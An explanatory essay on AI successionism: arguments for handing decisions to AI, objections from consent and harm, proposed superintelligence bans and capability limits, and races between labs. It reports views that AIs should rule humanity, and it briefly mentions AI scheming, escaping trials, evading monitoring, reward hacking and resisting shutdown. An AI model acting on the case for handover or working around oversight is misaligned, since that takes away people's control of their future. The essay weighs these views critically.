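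Effective accelerationists, or e/acc, do want to hurry. Their founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, talks of "having faith" in the universe's tendency towards more intelligent systems, and has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But a tendency in nature can be good or bad. Physical systems also tend towards disorder, and few people would want to speed that up. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* argues similarly that a formula for value is probably wrong if it implies that the best possible universe would be a uniform cloud of gas. The commenter adds that successionists don't have to maximise any single quantity, and could prefer successors who are kind and wise.

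The successor might be a civilisation that includes people, rather than a machine. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes it as a wiser civilisation that uses AI, according to the title of his interview with Faggella on The Trajectory, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*.

### Handing over without dying out

Some people want AI to take charge without humanity disappearing. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions while people live on. This would still be succession, since AIs would be in charge, but it avoids the worst objections to Shiller's proposal.

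Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to become wiser, faster and more virtuous than people, because their designers can aim for virtue, which evolution didn't do. Almost every past society made terrible moral mistakes, such as slavery, and it would be surprising if ours were an exception. Future mistakes could be even bigger, because if most minds are digital, people might ignore their suffering as they now ignore the suffering of wild animals.

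The proposal has strict conditions. There must be strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. They must be good at philosophy, and willing to change their values for good reasons but otherwise consistent in what they want. They must be intelligent enough for the decisions people give them, and they should first prove themselves on smaller jobs, such as running a company.

The condition about philosophy is the hardest to check. If an AI reaches a moral conclusion that people reject, it may have understood something they missed, or it may have made a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. But philosophers disagree about the questions that matter most here. Suppose a trillion people each have a well-being of 1. On one theory, the value of a population is its total well-being, so this one is worth one trillion.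 On another, an extra life makes the world better only if its well-being is above some critical level. If that level is 5, each of these lives counts as 1 − 5 = −4, and the population is worth minus four trillion. A panel of philosophers could judge whether an AI argues well about this, but not whether its answer is right.

Critics also say that handing power to machines would take away people's say in their own future. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand power to representatives, and that every generation eventually hands power to the next. But voters can remove their representatives at the next election, and parents usually have years to influence their children, whose needs will be much like their own.

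Bentham's Bulldog also suggests giving digital minds political rights. If they had the vote, they could become so numerous that they would make nearly all decisions, and a company that could run ten billion copies of its model could outvote the human race. People could prevent this by denying digital minds the vote or by not creating so many of them.

A compromise would leave the solar system to people and let AIs decide what happens everywhere else. Most people's plans don't involve other galaxies, so they would give up very little. But people could not enforce the agreement against much more capable machines, so they would have to rely on the machines' goodwill.

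The dispute reached the AI companies in late 2026, when Axios reported that executives at rival companies were criticising what it called a common view inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding this view in a statement that Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes at length. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised better and faster decisions. Even if they were right, he wrote, "we should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency".

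Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democracy is valuable only because it leads to good decisions, in which case a better decision-maker should replace it. Amodei thinks people are also entitled to govern themselves. If he is right, an AI would need their permission to govern, however wise it was.

### Permission and harm

It would be hard to get people's permission for machines to succeed humanity. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, writes that there are about 8.3 billion people on Earth and that about 8.3 billion of them don't want a superintelligence to take over. The second figure is rhetorical, but most people would almost certainly say no. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, also asks how the plans she hears in San Francisco account for most people's consent.

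The objection from consent also avoids the professor's mistake. Our ape-like ancestors never consented to having human descendants, but nobody made that choice for them. If a few companies build a successor, they will have made the choice for everyone else.

Even a majority vote might not be enough to justify handing control to much more capable machines. A later vote can normally reverse an earlier one, but this handover might be permanent. It would then bind everyone born afterwards, who had no vote.

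Succession could also harm people who are alive when it happens, most obviously by killing them. Some successionists seem untroubled by this. A researcher from a major AI company told Sigal Samuel at the New York event that it would be fine if humans didn't survive, because AIs learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. "So on the cosmic level, I'm okay with it," he said. But even if the human spirit did live on in AIs, the people killed would still have been harmed.

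Killing billions of people would be terribly wrong even if their successors were wonderful. This is a decisive objection to the researcher's position but not to Shiller's, which rules out killing. A peaceful handover would do less harm, though it could still take away much of what people are working for. Someone who had spent 30 years campaigning to change a country's laws would lose a great deal if people no longer made the laws.

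### How common is successionism?

Most of the evidence on how common this view is comes from anecdotes. Vox says that the idea is "not a fringe view", and reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium. But guests at an invitation-only event on replacing humanity aren't a fair sample, even of AI researchers. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said at the symposium that AI should remain a tool, Faggella told him that this was probably "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". His remark suggests that support for replacing humanity is rare elsewhere.

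Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but she doesn't think this view is popular. She finds it much more common for people to want to hand control to a benevolent AI. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* reports that only a few of the people Sun has met hope for a world of machines.

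People who build AI may still be drawn to successionism for reasons unrelated to the arguments for it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people who work on a technology they think might destroy humanity feel conflicted, and look for a story, such as successionism, in which they are heroes and the future is good. This is a reason not to give too much weight to the fact that AI researchers find successionism convincing, though it doesn't make successionism false.

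How many people count as successionists depends on the definition. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects to the term, which both Vox and the statistician Olle Häggström have used. Torres argues that it draws attention to people who want separate machines to replace us, and away from the larger number who want humans to become digital beings. Torres expects much the same outcome for everyone else either way, because powerful digital beings would have no reason to keep ordinary humans who used up resources.

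Torres has a point, since people who stayed as they are would lose their say in either case, as in Bernal's human zoo. Torres distinguishes "pro-extinctionists" from people who want ordinary humans to live on beside the digital beings, but thinks it totally implausible that both would last. Torres also counts Amodei as a pro-extinctionist, while conceding that Amodei is unlikely to say in public that humans should die out. Torres may be right that such plans would lead to human extinction, but people can support the plans without wanting that outcome.

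Musk is hard to classify. Teslo writes that Musk's interest in AI began as a way to fight Page's successionism. On 5 October 2026, however, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The AI critic Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Torres recounts in *The Nation* that Sam Altman used the same phrase in 2017, but for something to avoid. Altman wrote that people could either be the bootloader and then fade away or find a way to merge with machines.

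Yet Musk has also attacked what he calls the "extinctionist mindset". According to the Russian newspaper *Argumenty i Fakty*, he was talking about people who think the Earth would be better off without humans, and he said the universe is more interesting with humanity in it.

The two statements are compatible. Someone can be glad that humans exist and still think that their greatest achievement would be to start something that no longer needs them. Musk doesn't say in his post what should happen to people after that. There would be little reason to keep them if they mattered only for what they start. If they also make the universe more interesting, that is at least some reason to keep them, but it might justify keeping only a few thousand.

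## Could humanity decide not to build its successors?

People who think succession would be bad can act on that view only if they can still refuse to build their successors. Butler wanted them to destroy "every machine of every sort", and argued that if they could not, this proved they were already enslaved.

Butler's argument works only because he asks people to give up all their machines at once. People can depend on existing machines without having to build new ones. Victorian Britain could not have given up all its machines without starving, but it could refuse a new project. In 1882 the government stopped work on a tunnel under the English Channel because it feared an invasion, and the country went on depending on its railways as much as before.

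A weaker version of Butler's point still holds. People might be free to refuse each new machine and yet accept them all, because each one seems worth having at the time, just as a smoker can refuse any particular cigarette and still smoke twenty a day. Refusals can also be reversed. Britain stopped work on a Channel tunnel in the 1880s for fear of invasion, but trains have run under the Channel since 1994.

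A machine is easier to refuse before anyone relies on it. By refusing to build a superintelligence, people would forgo benefits they have never had, such as cures for diseases, though these might be very large. Switching one off after it had run the hospitals and the electricity grid for twenty years would be more like the sudden loss of steam power that the Erewhonian professor imagined.

### The washerwomen's mangle

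The Erewhonians took a milder version of Butler's advice. They destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years and banned further inventions. The parties agreed on that figure after arguing for several years about whether to spare the mangle, a machine with rollers that washerwomen used to press laundry. They finally ruled it dangerous and set the limit just far enough back to include it. Gillott (2011) points out in *Death by Mangle* that this made the mangle the oldest machine they destroyed.

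An age limit is easy to apply because officials only need to know when each machine was invented. But a machine's age is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In England in 1872, for example, people following the same rule would have kept muskets and destroyed telescopes.

The ban on mangles would also have taken away the washerwomen's living, though no mangle had ever posed the danger it was meant to prevent. Gillott finds several Victorian novels and magazines in which poor people keep out of the workhouse by taking in laundry to mangle. In one of George Eliot's stories, a woman loses her livelihood when she has to sell her mangle. Gillott reads the Erewhonian ban as a comment on the harsh Poor Law of 1834 and also as a sign that Butler wanted to weed out the weak. The second reading relies heavily on one comic detail.

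The civil wars that followed nearly ruined Erewhon and reportedly halved its population. The opponents of machines won by using every known improvement in weapons and inventing several new ones. Their ban lasted for centuries, probably partly because mountains cut the country off. At the end of the novel the traveller, back in England, plans to return by ship and take Erewhonians to work on sugar plantations in Queensland. If they attack him, he expects his task to be even simpler, because they have no gunpowder.

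Later proposals to restrict machines face the same difficulties. Their supporters have to say what the limit is and who will bear the burden, and get everyone to comply, including people in other countries.

### Giving up some research

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a well-known call for restraint in Wired (2000). He worried that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things from individual atoms and molecules) might all produce things that copy themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning not developing the technologies that are too dangerous, and therefore "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

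Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared many of Joy's fears but thought Joy wanted to give up far too much technology. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because engineers in many fields are making things smaller. Giving it up would be "economic suicide" and would deny treatment to the sick. It would also push the work underground, where less responsible people would continue it.

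Kurzweil accepted narrower bans, such as a guideline against building devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also liked a design in which a device must fetch the instructions for each copy from a secure central computer. This would give people the kind of control over reproduction that the factory owners in *R.U.R.* had but failed to use in time.

A narrow ban gives up less and is easier to agree on, but it helps only if the dangerous part can be separated from the rest. That is difficult with AI, because much of the research that makes a better assistant also brings superintelligence closer. Kurzweil's warning about underground work is less of a problem for AI for now, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. But the computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, so smaller and better-hidden groups may be able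 to do the same work later.

Joy thought people could check whether others were keeping their promises, but expected this to be harder than with nuclear weapons. Bomb tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure. He wrote that checking gets harder the more forbidden work looks like permitted work. An inspector who found a building full of AI chips could not tell from the chips alone whether they were training a tutor or a superintelligence.

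His example of success was biological weapons. The United States stopped developing them without waiting for other countries, reasoning that they were very hard to create but would then be easy for terrorists and hostile states to copy. An international convention followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for about twenty years. The United States still did not resume its own, which suggests that a country can hold back while a rival cheats if it expects to gain little from cheating too.

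Nuclear weapons are Joy's example of failure. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the United Nations never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Joy also notes that the scientists who built the first bomb had feared Hitler would get one, yet carried on after Germany surrendered. He suspects the project had too much momentum by then.

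### Drawing the line at superintelligence

In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would not apply to existing AI. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon among the signers. More than 65,000 people had signed by the time of the institute's October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

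This line avoids most of the washerwomen's problem, since nobody's livelihood depends on superintelligence yet. Where to draw it is less clear. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The institute's petition, as quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, uses "essentially all cognitive tasks" instead. A ban based on the first definition would cover a model that beat everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks, but a ban based on the second would not.

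Stuart Russell, who signed, says the proposal is a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense". Governments already treat new drugs this way. But a drug company can test a drug on a few volunteers first, and there may be no equally safe way to test a machine that could escape from the trial.

The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure counts everyone who didn't choose the 5% option as an opponent of the race. The 64% figure is a better guide to public opposition.

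Supporters have since tried to give such a prohibition legal force. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, CBS News reports. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. The plaintiffs relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings about the technology, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). An American statute or a California court order could not stop a laboratory in China.

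World leaders at the United Nations called for AI companies to slow down and coordinate. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this but said the situation needed practical solutions. In *We must pressure AI companies*, his colleague Brakel (2026) wanted immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

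### A speed limit for AI

Limiting how fast or how far AI may advance requires a way to measure its progress. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned machine if it were far beyond their understanding. Under their proposal, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The main requirement at the first threshold would be that people can still monitor what the models are doing.

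Their preferred measure is perplexity, which tracks text prediction and whose logarithm is the pretraining loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for it eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and is below 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next piece of text was equivalent to a choice among e^0.99 ≈ 2.7 equally likely options, and the newest models' uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among fewer than 2.3.

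Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that this misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with a score that combines many tests of ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
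|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that limiting only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. If its rewards are badly designed, models can learn to maximize their scores instead of doing what people want.

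Pachocki had admitted much of this. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists the drawbacks he named, including that companies test on different texts and that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. He and Altman both want other measurements used alongside perplexity, so Kaplan's example counts against a limit based on loss alone but not against one that combines loss with other measurements.

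A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows which abilities will appear at which score. Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance what models would be able to do at each level. A limit of 0.7, say, would therefore be a little like the limit of 271 years, because people could agree on it without knowing what lay on either side. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki proposed neither a first limit nor a date.

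Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. California's 2025 AI safety law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer. He would rather combine tests of finished models, checks on how well they can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He also wants companies to wait before using a new model to help build its successor. Auditors seem the most useful of these, because they can notice problems nobody thought to measure.

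Microsoft has proposed restricting what its models do rather than how capable they are. Its draft code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. If this succeeded, people could build very capable machines that never became successors. But Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, and writing a rule is much easier than training a model to follow it when it interferes with a task.

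### Who would stop first?

Competition is the most obvious reason to expect such efforts to fail. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who then started his own AI company, as Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* recounts. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say the institute's campaigns would help China catch up.

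Whether rivals can agree to stop depends on what each would gain by cheating. Suppose two companies each value a joint pause at 10, a race between them at 3, racing alone at 8, and pausing alone at 0. A company that thinks its rival will pause with probability q can expect 10q from pausing and 8q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 5q from racing. It should pause if q is above 0.6. Inspectors could make this agreement work just by convincing each company that the other had stopped.

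But if racing ahead alone is worth 12, racing brings 3 + 9q, which is more than 10q whatever the rival does. The companies would then need penalties as well as inspectors. Which case is more realistic depends partly on how dangerous superintelligence is. A company that expects to lose control of the machine it builds gains little by building it first, so people who disagree about the danger will also tend to disagree about whether a pause could hold.

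Companies have sometimes held back on their own. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, "at a real competitive cost". This is good evidence that a company can refuse to sell a model it has built. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it gave up one version and some time.

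Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Dario Amodei also wants a law letting regulators block training they consider too risky. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (techtrenches.dev) objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. It adds that the company's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

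The delay is at least six weeks, and Mathur puts the American lead over China at generally six to 12 months, so American companies could all pause for six weeks and probably still be ahead. The Statement's prohibition has no end date, so they could not observe it for long without losing that lead unless China accepted it too.

Other technologies show that restraint can last for decades. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine do. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have produced a cloned human baby since. But there was never much money in cloning people, and most countries without nuclear weapons had allies or treaties to protect them. Superintelligence could bring far larger profits than cloning, along with military power.

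AI is easier to restrain than cloning in one respect, because it depends on advanced chips that companies can print only with ASML's machines. Governments that agreed on a limit could enforce much of it by controlling who gets the chips. But they would first have to agree, and the plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946 because governments could not agree on it.

### "We cannot stop at this point"

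Some of the people building AI think it is too late to stop. A developer at a large AI company told Teslo that superintelligence is something "we cannot stop at this point". He expected a benevolent AI to then rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no other option and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo writes that the developer sounded resigned.

The developer may be right that he can't stop this alone. If he resigned, his employer would replace him, and if his employer stopped, its rivals would continue. But it doesn't follow that people can't stop it together. Voters remove governments even though no single voter can decide an election. The developer's belief is also partly self-fulfilling, because people who think they can't stop a project have no reason to try.

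Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) starts from a similar worry and reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks that once a superintelligence exists, even an aligned one, there will be very strong pressure to hand control to it, and that every known alternative looks worse. If nobody can come up with a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, he argues, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one. He and the developer largely agree about what happens after people build a superintelligence, but disagree about whether people can still choose not to build it.

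The evidence so far favours Mowshowitz. Companies have delayed or withdrawn models when they wanted to, and no government has yet tried to enforce a limit and failed. Joy similarly did not believe in 2000 that people had gone too far to change course, but he wrote that "we aren't trying yet".
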